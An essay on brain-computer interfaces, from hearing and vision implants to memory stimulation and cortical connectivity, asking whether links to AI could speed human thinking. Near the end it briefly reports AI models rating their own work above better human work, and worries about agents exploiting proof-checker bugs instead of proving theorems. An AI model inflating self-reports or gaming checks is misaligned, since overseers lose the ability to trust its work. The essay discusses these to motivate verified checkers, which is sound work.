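The implant can work with so few electrodes because people can understand speech even when it is drastically simplified. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues replaced recorded speech with three bands of noise that kept only the changes in loudness, and listeners still understood nearly all of it. The implant depends on a brain that already knows how to interpret speech, which fits Bostrom's argument. It restores hearing but doesn't let anyone take in a conversation faster.

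Artificial touch has given a clearer gain in speed. In a 2021 experiment by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues, a paralysed man used an implant to pick up and move objects with a robotic arm. When sensors in the robot's hand triggered stimulation of the touch area of his brain, he felt the contact as if on his own hand. With this feedback, his median time for each task fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2, mostly because he spent less time trying to grip the objects. People with working hands already have this feedback, so they shouldn't expect the same gain.

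### Why sight is so hard to restore

Companies have spent decades on implants for blind people, and most of their early products failed. The best known, Argus II, sent pictures from a camera to 60 electrodes on the retina. In a trial of 30 people described in *Visual Neurorestoration*, 96% got better at locating objects, but only 23% got better at telling which way a set of stripes ran. The sharpest vision anyone achieved with the device was 20/1260 (Shah, Pathuri and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*), which means that person had to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 1,260 feet. The usual threshold for legal blindness in the United States is 20/200. The manufacturer discontinued the device in 2019, when more than 350 people had one.

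| Implant | Where it stimulates | Electrodes or pixels | What users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus II | Surface of the retina | 60 | Large objects and movement, 20/1260 at best |
| Alpha IMS | Under the retina | About 1,500 | 20/546 at best |
| PRIMA | Under the retina | 378 | Letters and words, 20/417 on average without zoom |
| Orion | Surface of the visual cortex | 60 | Spots of light that help locate objects and movement |
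| ICVP | Inside the visual cortex | 544 | Very crude vision, like looking through a colander |

PRIMA has given the best results so far, though it has a quarter as many pixels as Alpha IMS. It is for people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration, a common eye disease of old age. In *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025) tested 32 people a year after surgery. 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before, and 27 could read letters, numbers or words at home. They could magnify the camera's picture up to 12 times, which helped them read letters too small for the implant's pixels. But 19 of the 38 people who had the surgery had a serious complication, and questionnaire answers showed no clear change in daily life. Science Corporation (2026), which makes PRIMA, now sells it in Europe.

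PRIMA probably works well partly because it uses so much of the visual system's normal processing. It stimulates cells early in the retina, which process the signal before it goes to the brain. Argus II also stimulated nerve fibres passing by from other parts of the retina, so users saw spots of light in the wrong places. Those users had a different disease from PRIMA's, so the comparison is inexact, but it supports Bostrom's point that the brain's own processing matters more than the amount of data.

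The device's capacity is also far higher than reading requires. PRIMA's glasses project 30 images a second onto its 378 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be on or off, that would allow 11,340 bits per second, more than 500 times the roughly 20 that ordinary reading takes. Nobody using the device has read at a rate close to that capacity.

People whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work need an implant in the brain. Koff (2026), in *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, reports six-year results for six people who received one such implant, Orion. They got better at finding targets and detecting movement, and the only serious complication was one seizure. A third person received another implant, the ICVP, in 2026. Laws (2026), in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, reports that the device won't let users read or recognise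 faces, but its developers hope it will help with simpler visual tasks.

### Neuralink's Blindsight

Blindsight, Neuralink's implant for the visual cortex, works in much the same way. A camera sends images to the implant, which stimulates the cortex to produce spots of light. According to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*, Musk said in June 2025 that it was working in monkeys, one of which had carried an implant for about three years. He had predicted a first human implant in early 2026, according to Insight's *Musk says Neuralink could restore vision to blind next year*. In Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*, published that November, he said the engineering was ready and the company was waiting for regulators.

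On 3 December 2026, Musk said the first operation would happen soon but gave no date, and Neuralink had not yet released any human results (Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision*). According to zhangguanghua's *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (2026), none of the trials Neuralink has registered in the United States is for restoring vision. But TechCentral.ie's *Neuralink develops bionic eye to treat blindness* (2025) describes a registered study of a bionic eye involving Neuralink and Californian and Spanish researchers.

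Musk expects Blindsight to start with "low resolution, like Atari graphics" (MobiHealthNews, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink device Blindsight gets FDA breakthrough device designation*), and later to surpass natural vision and show people infrared or radar. If Blindsight had 1,024 electrodes, like the N1, and each produced a separate dot, the picture would be a 32-by-32 grid. That could mean a great deal to a blind person, but seeing infrared wouldn't help a sighted person understand a report any faster.

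### From reading an answer to knowing it

Tim Urban hopes a brain link will deliver much more than pictures. In his essay for Wait But Why, he and the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam describe four levels at which a link might give someone access to all the knowledge on the internet. At the first level, the person asks for a fact and the answer appears as text in their mind's eye.

In 2020 Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and colleagues tried to show people letters by stimulating the visual cortex. People saw only separate blobs when the researchers switched on several electrodes at once, but they recognised the letter when the current swept from one electrode to the next, as if someone were tracing it on their palm. Blind participants identified up to 86 shapes a minute. If every shape were a letter in a word, that would be about 17 words a minute, compared with 238 for ordinary reading.

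Even with a perfect version, she would have to read text. She wouldn't need to look at her phone, but she would probably still be limited to about 300 words a minute.

### Could a downloaded fact feel like a memory?

At Urban's second level, the user asks for a fact and a second later knows it, as if she had remembered it. Animal experiments suggest this is possible in principle. In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues genetically altered mice so that neurons active while a mouse explored one box would later respond to light. They then put the mouse in a second box and gave it electric shocks while using light to reactivate those neurons. Back in the first box, the mouse froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there.

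The mouse had acquired a simple false memory, with about one bit of information: whether a box is dangerous. The researchers also had to let the mouse explore the first box so they could identify which neurons represented it. They therefore linked two things the mouse had already experienced and didn't teach it about a new place.

Memory prostheses for people mostly strengthen memories that the person is already forming. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming new memories. They recorded its activity while the patients remembered pictures, and built a model of the patterns that went with correct answers. When they stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns, the patients did about 35% better on memory tests.

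A second device from the same research programme came closer to writing a particular kind of content. Brent Roeder and colleagues (2024) worked out a stimulation pattern for each of several categories of picture, such as animals or tools, and applied it while 14 patients looked at pictures. Memory changed significantly in 22% of the combinations of patient and category. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, so memory got worse in more than a third of those cases.

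Other results are just as mixed. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the side of the brain only when a patient's brain activity suggested that she was about to forget a word. This raised recall by 15% in 25 patients, which is like remembering 4.6 words from a list of 12 instead of 4. But when Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without timing it this way, the patients' memory got worse. Nearly all the patients in both studies had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so healthy people might gain less.

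None of these devices has given anyone a fact that she hadn't seen or heard.

### Facts that are simply there

At the third level, the person knows any fact as soon as she wants it, without asking, and can't tell whether it came from her brain or the internet. No experiment has come close to this, because an implant would have to detect what she needs to know as well as write the answer into her brain.

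The main difficulty would be working out which fact matters, not sending it quickly. Another reader in the 2014 discussion imagined a tool that would look up answers before people knew they had a question, and pointed out that it would need only a narrow channel. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that he is always tired, craves salt and has dark patches on his skin. She thinks of Addison's disease, a rare failure of the adrenal glands, because she has read about it. If that knowledge were only on the internet, nothing in her brain would prompt her to look for it. An AI would have to notice the connection for her, and it could tell her today by putting two words on a screen.

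### Can anyone download *Moby-Dick*?

Urban's fourth level is deep understanding. His example is downloading *Moby-Dick* and being able to discuss its themes as if one had read it. Naam thinks this will take a very long time, if it ever happens.

*Moby-Dick* takes nearly 15 hours to read, and Musk's megabit link could transmit it in about a second. But having the text in memory isn't the same as having read the book. During those 15 hours, a reader may admire Captain Ahab at first, remember a boss like him, and change her mind when the crew begins to suffer. The file doesn't contain her opinion of Ahab, so an implant could only give her somebody else's, or she could work out her own from the downloaded text, which would again take time.

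### Speeding up learning

A less ambitious approach is to help the brain learn faster from ordinary experience. Wait But Why mentions rat experiments in which priming certain neurons made the animals learn two or three times as fast, but the effects in people are much smaller.

Fernando Llanos and colleagues (2020) taught English speakers to distinguish Mandarin's four tones while stimulating a branch of the vagus nerve through the skin of the ear. People who received the stimulation with the two easier tones identified tones about 13% better on average than people who received none. Stimulation with the two harder tones didn't help. The experiment had only 36 participants, but it is an example of a device that improves learning without delivering any information about what to learn.

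Weak currents through the scalp have a poorer record. When Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people, they found no reliable effect on thinking or memory. Some later studies of repeated sessions had better results, though many of those studies were small.

### Why nobody can download the piano

Jiang calls the idea of writing complete abilities into the brain the "input myth", and uses piano playing to explain the problem. Suppose a device copied the activity of a concert pianist's cortex into a beginner's. The pianist's brain sends commands suited to her own finger lengths and muscles. It also predicts how each key will feel and sound, and corrects the next movement when the prediction is wrong. In the beginner's body, the same commands would put the fingers in the wrong places, and the corrections would be wrong too.

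Riding a bicycle raises the same problem. The rider's brain, inner ear, muscles and bicycle continually adjust to one another, and she learns by wobbling and correcting the wobble. Jiang accepts that stimulation could speed up this learning by giving the rider better feedback, but she would still have to calibrate the skill to her own body.

Existing patterns of brain activity constrain how quickly monkeys learn to control a cursor with a brain implant. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues trained monkeys to do this, then changed how the decoder turned neural activity into movement. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new decoder used combinations of activity that their neurons already produced, but mostly failed to learn it that day if it required unfamiliar combinations. In later experiments, monkeys learned new combinations over several days of training.

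An implant might still give someone a goal to practise towards. Wenchan Zhao and colleagues (2019) raised young zebra finches that had never heard an adult sing, and used pulses of light to activate a connection in the brain that normally carries memories of a tutor's song. Birds given long pulses grew up to sing longer syllables than birds given short pulses. The pulses had implanted a memory of how long a syllable should last, but the birds still had to learn to sing it.

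### Is knowledge easier to write than skill?

Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and concepts directly into the brain. Facts give some reason for optimism because they don't depend on the learner's body, and people often learn one from a single sentence. In 2015 Matias Ison and colleagues recorded neurons in patients who were learning to associate people with places. A neuron that had responded only to a picture of a particular person could begin to respond to the place too, sometimes after the patient had seen the two together just once. So learning to associate two familiar things may take only a small change in the brain.

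To make that change, a device would have to find the neurons that represent each thing in that person's brain, and nobody knows how to do this for thousands of ideas. Adding many facts at once might also damage what the person already knows. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly, because rapid changes to the cortex would disrupt knowledge already stored there. They based this partly on artificial neural networks, which tend to lose old material when they learn new material too fast.

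The benefit may also come from better memory rather than faster input. Suppose a medical student has to learn 10,000 facts, each ten words long. She could read them all once in about seven hours, yet she needs years to learn them, because she forgets most of what she reads and has to work out how the facts fit together. Delivering the text instantly would save her seven hours per reading, but a device that made her remember everything after one reading could save her months, and it wouldn't need a high-bandwidth connection.

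## Could the brain come to use an AI as an additional part of itself?

A chess player with 30 legal moves seriously considers only a few, because some process she can't observe brings those few to mind. Suppose an AI exchanged signals with the parts of her brain that carry out this process. She would still examine one line of play at a time, and her choice of move would still convey at most about 5 bits. But if she spent a minute on each candidate, and the best move came to mind first instead of fifth, she would find it in one minute instead of five.

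The AI in this proposal would work before the central bottleneck, so the limit of 10 bits per second on a person's choices doesn't directly refute the idea. But a program could just show a chess player the best move on a screen. To be worth the surgery, the AI would have to improve her own thinking, for example by helping her see why the move is good.

### How two hemispheres work as one brain

The brain's two hemispheres already cooperate this closely. When someone looks at the middle of the word "teapot", her right hemisphere receives "tea" and her left receives "pot", yet she reads a single word. The hemispheres exchange signals mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres.

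Surgeons have cut this bundle in some people with severe epilepsy. In 1996 Elizabeth Franz and colleagues found that these patients could draw a different shape with each hand at the same time, which most people find very hard. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues found that such patients searched a display about twice as fast when the items covered both halves of their field of vision, while other people got no such benefit. So the two hemispheres can do some work in parallel, and the connection between them sometimes interferes with it.

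But cutting the bundle doesn't remove the queue for decisions. Harold Pashler and colleagues reported in 1994 that when each hemisphere responded to its own signal with its own hand, the second response was still delayed. Something deeper in the brain apparently delays both hemispheres, and it might also delay an AI connected to the cortex. The chess player could still benefit, because the AI would help with the work before the decision.

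People born without a corpus callosum often score in the normal range on intelligence tests. But in a 2019 review, Warren Brown and Lynn Paul list slow mental processing and trouble with complex new problems among the main effects of the condition. This suggests that connections inside the brain affect how fast people think. However, people with the condition lack nearly 200 million fibres, so we can't infer much from their difficulties about the benefit of adding a few thousand.

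### What an AI would need

To work with a brain as closely as one hemisphere works with the other, an AI would need:

- connections to enough neurons, in the areas that do the relevant thinking
- a translation between the brain's patterns of activity and the AI's own internal numbers
- signals that travel both ways fast enough to affect a thought while it is forming
- a way for the brain to learn what the AI's signals mean.

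In *Prosthetic connectivity*, on LessWrong, tsvibt (2022) suggests a way to get a translation without asking anyone to label their thoughts. A machine-learning model would be trained to predict the activity of some recorded neurons between 0.1 and 5 seconds ahead, and electrodes would send its predictions back into the brain. The model could learn by comparing each prediction with the next few seconds of recording.

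If this worked, it would literally speed up thought, because the brain would receive some of its own results before it had finished working them out. But the model could predict only what the recorded activity already determines, and the player's next thought may depend on a move her opponent hasn't made. If she was about to overlook a threat, an accurate prediction might only lead her to the same mistake sooner.

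Another LessWrong post, *research direction be the agi you want to see in the world*, proposes much the same thing and estimates how long the training would take. It assumes the model needs about 5 trillion bits of data, as much as the text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Recording whether each of 3,000 neurons is firing, ten times a second, gives 30,000 bits per second. The post's estimate is 17 years, but its own figures work out to about five years of continuous recording. A model that had already learned from other people's brains might need less data.

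The same post suggests that artificial networks could do in 0.7 milliseconds what takes neurons up to 70 milliseconds. But Serruya argues that the way neurons combine incoming signals limits them to about 100 to 200 steps per second. An AI could do a lot of work between those steps, but it would have to exchange signals with the neurons at their pace.

The AI's distance from the brain would also matter. tsvibt estimates that signals cross between the hemispheres in a few milliseconds. If the AI ran in a data centre 1,000 kilometres away, a round trip through the cable would take about 10 milliseconds, not counting the AI's processing time. A large model might therefore need a smaller one near the person's head to handle the fastest exchanges.

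### How many connections does the brain use?

Matching the number of fibres in the corpus callosum would take about a quarter of a million Neuralink N1 implants, which have 1,024 electrodes each. But two areas of the brain seem to be connected by far fewer fibres.

*An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (Rosen and Halgren, 2022) used brain scans of 1,065 people to estimate how many axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, connect different areas of the cortex. The scans show only whether one connection is stronger than another. Rosen and Halgren converted strength into numbers of axons using the corpus callosum, where researchers had counted axons under a microscope. It has 370,000 axons per square millimetre and an average cross-section of 689 square millimetres, so it contains about 260 million axons. They applied the same conversion to connections among 360 areas,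 180 in each hemisphere.

| Connection | Estimated axons | N1 implants with as many electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two hemispheres | 260 million | about 250,000 |
| Between one area and all the others, on average | 13.5 million | about 13,000 |
| Between two areas in the same hemisphere, mean | 67,000 | 66 |
| Between two core language areas | 58,000 | 57 |
| Between two areas in the same hemisphere, median | 6,200 | 6 |

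(The two averages come from dividing Rosen and Halgren's totals by the number of areas or pairs of areas.)

The idea looks much more feasible if we use the median. Surgeons already put ten or more electrodes into some epilepsy patients' brains to find the source of their seizures, so six implants isn't an absurd number. Zheng and Meister use a generous figure of 100 bits per second for each axon in the optic nerve. At that rate, 6,200 axons could carry 620,000 bits per second, so the megabit link that Musk hopes for would have more capacity than a typical connection between two areas of the brain.

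A second set of scans gave a median of only about 1,100 axons. Rosen and Halgren think their figures are probably right to within a factor of ten. In their commentary *The highways and byways of the brain*, Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022) caution that the conversion may not hold as well outside the corpus callosum.

But the median describes a single link between two areas, and the network is dense. Half of all the axons between areas run to an immediate neighbour, and a few strong connections raise the mean to 11 times the median. An average area exchanges signals with the rest of the cortex through about 13.5 million axons, so an AI with 6,200 connections would resemble one of an area's weaker links more than an additional area. Two areas with few direct connections can also send signals to each other through the areas between them, but an implant with only a few sites might not be able to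 use such indirect routes.

An electrode is a poor substitute for an axon. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos suggest that a few axons can have a large effect because they form powerful connections at sensitive places on the receiving neurons and nearby circuits amplify the signal. In the visual cortex, for example, only about 5% of the connections come from the part of the brain that relays signals from the eyes. An electrode instead excites whatever neurons are near it. It also lacks the feedback that a neuron can get from the neurons it signals to, and tsvibt thinks the brain may need this feedback in order to learn.

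*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a later post by tsvibt, estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take over a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. The million figure is a guess, but it is closer than the median to the number of connections an average brain area has.

Adding that many electrodes could do a lot of damage, since tsvibt says current ones kill more neurons than they record. If each of a million electrodes killed ten neurons, that would be 10 million, or about 0.06% of the cortex's 16 billion. Although that is a small share, the losses would all be in the places the AI was supposed to help. The electrodes would also have to last for years. Musk and Neuralink (2019) said a fully implanted device would require, among other things, long-lasting materials that the body tolerates and dense, low-power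 electronics.

### Can a brain learn to use new connections?

Even with a million good connections, the brain would have to learn to use them. The best evidence on how hard this would be comes from the monkeys that quickly adapted to some new cursor decoders but not to others.

In that experiment, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues recorded from about 90 electrodes in each monkey's motor cortex (*Neural constraints on learning*, 2014). The activity could in principle have varied in 90 independent ways, but the neurons' firing rates tended to rise and fall together, and about ten patterns described most of this shared variation. If two neurons receive the same input, for example, it is hard for one to fire faster while the other slows down.

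The monkeys quickly learned the decoders that changed only which way each familiar pattern moved the cursor. Sadtler compared this to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand, according to the US research institute NICHD. The other decoders required unfamiliar patterns, and the monkeys had hardly improved after 400 to 600 attempts. Both kinds of decoder had made the monkeys equally bad at first, so the second kind wasn't simply more disruptive.

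Matthew Golub, with Sadtler, Oby and colleagues, later found that even the successful monkeys had relied on a fixed set of patterns. They had learned to use these old patterns for new movements, although others would have worked better.

A paralysed person had similar trouble in an experiment reported in *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex* (Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2019). When the decoder changed, the participant could compensate by aiming somewhere else, but the participant's neurons failed to adapt when no change of aim would work.

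Longer practice helps both monkeys and people. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the man who typed 110 characters a minute by trying to move his fingers had started at 30 to 40. The researchers recalibrated his decoder every day but didn't change its design. The AI could also do some of the adapting. In simulations in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, a decoder that tracked changes in the brain's shared patterns helped performance recover even when the task required unfamiliar patterns.

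If thinking works like moving a cursor, people could quickly learn to use AI signals that combine ideas they already have. A concept unlike any they know might take much longer to learn. Sadtler and colleagues raise a similar possibility about creativity, but tested only movement.

None of this shows that the brain gained capacity. The monkeys moved a cursor using neurons that would normally help move an arm, and the man regained an ability he had lost. The evidence that a new skill needn't damage an old one is better. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that learning a new task changed the brain activity monkeys used for a familiar one, without making them worse at it. But the monkeys did one task at a time, so the study doesn't show that they could do both at once.

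### Extra thumbs and arms

An extra limb is a simpler test of whether people can add a body part without losing the use of another. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba, Tamar Makin and colleagues gave 20 people a robotic thumb to wear beside the little finger for five days. The participants moved it by pressing with their big toes, and learned to pick up several balls or wine glasses with one hand. They could also use it while doing arithmetic.

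The thumb made one hand more useful, but its wearers had to control it with their toes, which is little trouble while sitting but much more while walking. Neuroscience News reported that using the thumb can also change how the brain represents the hand. In scans after training, the patterns for the natural fingers had become less distinct from one another, although this seemed to fade within about a week.

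Christian Penaloza and Shuichi Nishio tested something closer to a brain link in 2018. Fifteen people balanced a ball on a board with both hands while an EEG cap let them control a robotic arm by imagining that it was grasping a bottle. Eight of them did both tasks well, and the other seven struggled. The extra arm added to what those eight could do, since their own hands were busy. But they only had to choose occasionally between grasping and letting go, and each choice conveyed just one bit of information.

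The clearest success occurred naturally, in a mother and son born with six fingers on each hand, whom Carsten Mehring, Etienne Burdet and colleagues studied in 2019. The extra fingers had their own muscles and nerves and their own area of activity in the brain. Both mother and son could move them independently, and could do some things with one hand that usually take two, such as tying shoelaces. The extra finger increased what one hand could do, with no sign that the other fingers had suffered. But the pair had used their extra fingers all their lives, and the researchers didn't find that the pair could make more decisions per second.

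### What happens when brains are linked?

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue links their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most signals from the senses to the cortex. Susan Dominus reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2011 that when doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at the other, both brains responded. She also described one twin trying to scrape ketchup off her tongue when only her sister was eating it. The family says the twins can also communicate without speaking.

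The twins are the best evidence that two human brains can learn to share signals directly. They had large advantages over an adult with an implant, because living tissue connects their brains and their brains developed with it. They still have separate personalities and sometimes disagree. Each seems to have access to some of what the other senses, but there don't appear to be any published tests of whether they can solve problems faster than two people talking to each other.

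Artificial links between people have been much cruder. In a 2019 experiment by Rajesh Rao and colleagues, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether the falling block should turn. EEG picked up each person's answer, and a magnetic pulse to the head delivered it to a third person as a flash of light. The third person, who couldn't see where the block would land, made the right choice about 81% of the time. Each sender had to decide before transmitting a single bit, so saying the answer aloud would have been faster.

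In 2015, Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory linked the brains of up to four rats, using implants that both recorded and stimulated brain activity. On simple tasks, such as telling two patterns of stimulation apart, the linked rats did at least as well as single rats. Combining the four brains' responses may have averaged out individual errors, as averaging the readings of four thermometers does, and a computer did some of the combining. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether each rat could think better because of the others.

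### Would a connected AI make anyone better at thinking?

tsvibt thinks it would make more sense to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue than to a computer. More than half of the human cerebrum is white matter, which consists mostly of long fibres. Fast fibres are thick, so evolution may not have been able to fit some useful connections inside the skull. Thin wires might provide some of them. Linking two people might need only 10,000 connections rather than a million, since each person can already think well alone, though tsvibt isn't sure that the link would make them much better at solving problems.

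Another of tsvibt's ideas is to send signals from the areas used for abstract thought to the visual cortex, which is very good at finding patterns. Tens of thousands of connections might be enough. This would reallocate capacity, leaving the visual cortex with less for seeing, but someone working on a proof with her eyes closed might accept that.

A more basic problem with computers, according to tsvibt, is that nobody knows what computation to run. A computer could show someone a compass, infrared light or the result of a calculation, but glasses or a screen could do nearly as well. tsvibt knows of no program that would make someone much better at hard philosophical problems, even with a perfect implant.

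A commenter who had spent a few years researching the subject disagreed, arguing that researchers have so far put implants mainly in areas for movement and the senses, so the modest results don't show what would happen in areas used for mathematics or imagination. The commenter cited Rosen and Halgren's low numbers and proposed about six implants, each with 1,000 to 10,000 connections. A computer would simulate extra cortex, using a small neural network for each column of neurons. The commenter guessed that a tenfold increase in effective brain volume would raise someone's ability by at least seven standard deviations, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally.

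Nobody has tried this, and an AI could learn a useful computation that no programmer knows how to write. But it would need a measure of success to learn from, and it is easier to measure whether a cursor hit its target than whether a philosopher's idea was good. The guess about brain volume also goes far beyond the evidence. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled studies of brain size and intelligence in 2022 and found a correlation of about 0.24. At that correlation, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score only 3 or 4 IQ points higher on average, and nobody can extrapolate from that to a brain ten times the size.

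Researchers could test part of the idea without surgery. *Research direction be the agi you want to see in the world* suggests connecting a main artificial network to a helper network and measuring how many connections they need before the main one improves. Researchers could also compare networks trained together from the start with networks joined after the main one has finished training. The second case is closer to an adult getting an implant.

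Serruya, who doubts that extra channels would make even a bonobo more capable, expects development to matter a great deal. He wants to build a parallel system with the kinds of circuits that evolution has proved useful, and let it develop alongside the person's brain. His proposal goes beyond wiring someone to neurons in a dish. In current experiments with such neurons, he says, most of the learning happens in the digital decoder, not in the living cells.

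The six-fingered family and the Hogan twins fit Serruya's view because their brains developed with the extra parts. These cases don't show that an adult brain could come to use a machine as part of itself, and few parents would agree to put an experimental implant in a healthy baby.

The AI would also need to stay the same long enough for an adult to learn to use it. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009) found that monkeys who practised with an unchanging decoder developed a stable pattern of brain activity for it, which they could readily recall the next day. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may represent the same idea with completely different numbers. Unless the company kept the signals to and from the brain the same, each upgrade could force the user to start learning again.

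## Would a brain link let people keep pace with advanced AI?

Suppose a programmer works for an hour with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without asking about each one. She spends 6 minutes giving it instructions, 18 reading what it has produced, 24 judging whether the work is right, and 12 waiting. A brain link that let her give instructions ten times as fast would save 5.4 minutes and, by Amdahl's law, make her 1.1 times as fast overall. If it also doubled her reading speed, she would save another 9 minutes and be 1.3 times as fast.

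### Where the hour goes

These shares are only an illustration. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how people divide their time when working with the agents of 2026, and the nearest studies followed people who still wrote much of the code themselves. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers label recordings of themselves using GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. The programmers spent about 12% of their time writing prompts and 22% considering and checking suggestions. A link that made prompting instant would have made them at most 1.13 times as fast. In 2025 the research organisation METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting for it.

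The programmer could spend her 12 minutes of waiting on another agent. Each piece of work would then take 48 minutes of her time. A link that made instructing and reading instant would leave only the 24 minutes of judging, so she would be twice as fast. Running more agents wouldn't raise that limit, but a link that also helped her judge might. Proposals to make an AI part of the brain are meant to provide that help.

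As AI improves, people spend a smaller share of their time describing what they want and a larger share checking what the AI decided. A programmer once had to describe each function she wanted. Now she can write "add refunds to the booking site", and an AI agent reads the existing code, works out which files to change, and drafts the email to the customer. The agent has seen many other refund systems, so it can guess most of what she wants. But it also decides whether someone who cancels the night before gets any money back. She never mentioned that, so she has to find the decision in the agent's work and decide whether she agrees.

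Suppose her instructions shrink from 6 minutes to 2, while the agent does twice as much work for her to read and judge. The job now takes 98 minutes, including the same 12 of waiting. Giving instructions ten times as fast would save less than 2 minutes, or about 2%. Doubling her reading speed as well would still make her 1.25 times as fast. So if AI gets better at guessing what people want, Musk's complaint that people are "output bound" becomes less true, and most of what a link could offer is faster delivery of information to the brain. The evidence for that benefit is the least encouraging, because people seem to reach the limit of how fast they can understand information well before the limit of how fast their eyes can take it in.

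A person using an AI agent could skip much of the checking if the agent rarely made mistakes, but agents aren't that reliable yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so an agent's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute for checking it.

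### How fast does AI write?

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a speed of 103 tokens a second for one of Anthropic's models, among the strongest available to the public, when it is set to think hardest. That is about 4,600 words a minute, since a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* give lower speeds for two other leading models. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in July 2026 was Mercury 2, which could write a short novel in under a minute.

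| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with a person reading 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 2,400 | 10 times as fast |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 15 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 103 | 4,600 | 19 times |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 42,000 | about 180 times |

The gaps in the table are far smaller than the factor of 10 billion that follows from Musk's figures, because the table compares text with text, while his figures compare text with the capacity of a cable. At 5 bits per word, Claude Fable 5.2 writes at nearly 400 bits per second, about 40 times the rate of a fast typist.

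Even that overstates how fast the model is to work with. At maximum effort, it takes nearly four minutes to begin its answer and averages 44 minutes on each of Artificial Analysis' test tasks. Here the person waits for the AI, the reverse of Musk's comparison to talking to a tree.

A single model's speed can rise quickly, though. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than the previous version, and customers who pay double can get them up to 2.5 times as fast (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Companies can also run many copies at once. A thousand copies of Claude Fable 5.2 would write 4.6 million words a minute, and a person would need about eight working weeks to read one minute's output.

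Teams of agents already work at roughly this scale. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote the 13 million lines in 11 days, an average of 14 lines a second. If each line holds ten words, someone reading 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take four and a half years to read them all.

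### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

Two months later, people had to decide whether to believe an even longer proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. That is probably more Lean than people have written in total, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

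At the same ten words a line and 240 words a minute, one reader would need about 11,800 hours, or nearly six working years, to read the proof. A link that doubled her reading speed would cut that to about three years. But the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean's library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that the program nanoda checked the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and that another program, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

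People still had to read the final statement to make sure it really was the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker confirms only that the steps lead to that statement. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, which is only a few lines long, and the definitions it depends on. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version, in case a changed definition somewhere in the 17 million lines had made it easier to prove. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

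People still need a reason to trust the checkers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this became urgent in 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding bugs and found several in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, although Breitner hadn't seen one try this without being told to. He therefore built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. People who trust con-leche rely on a far smaller program and the argument for it, instead of 17 million lines that nobody can read.

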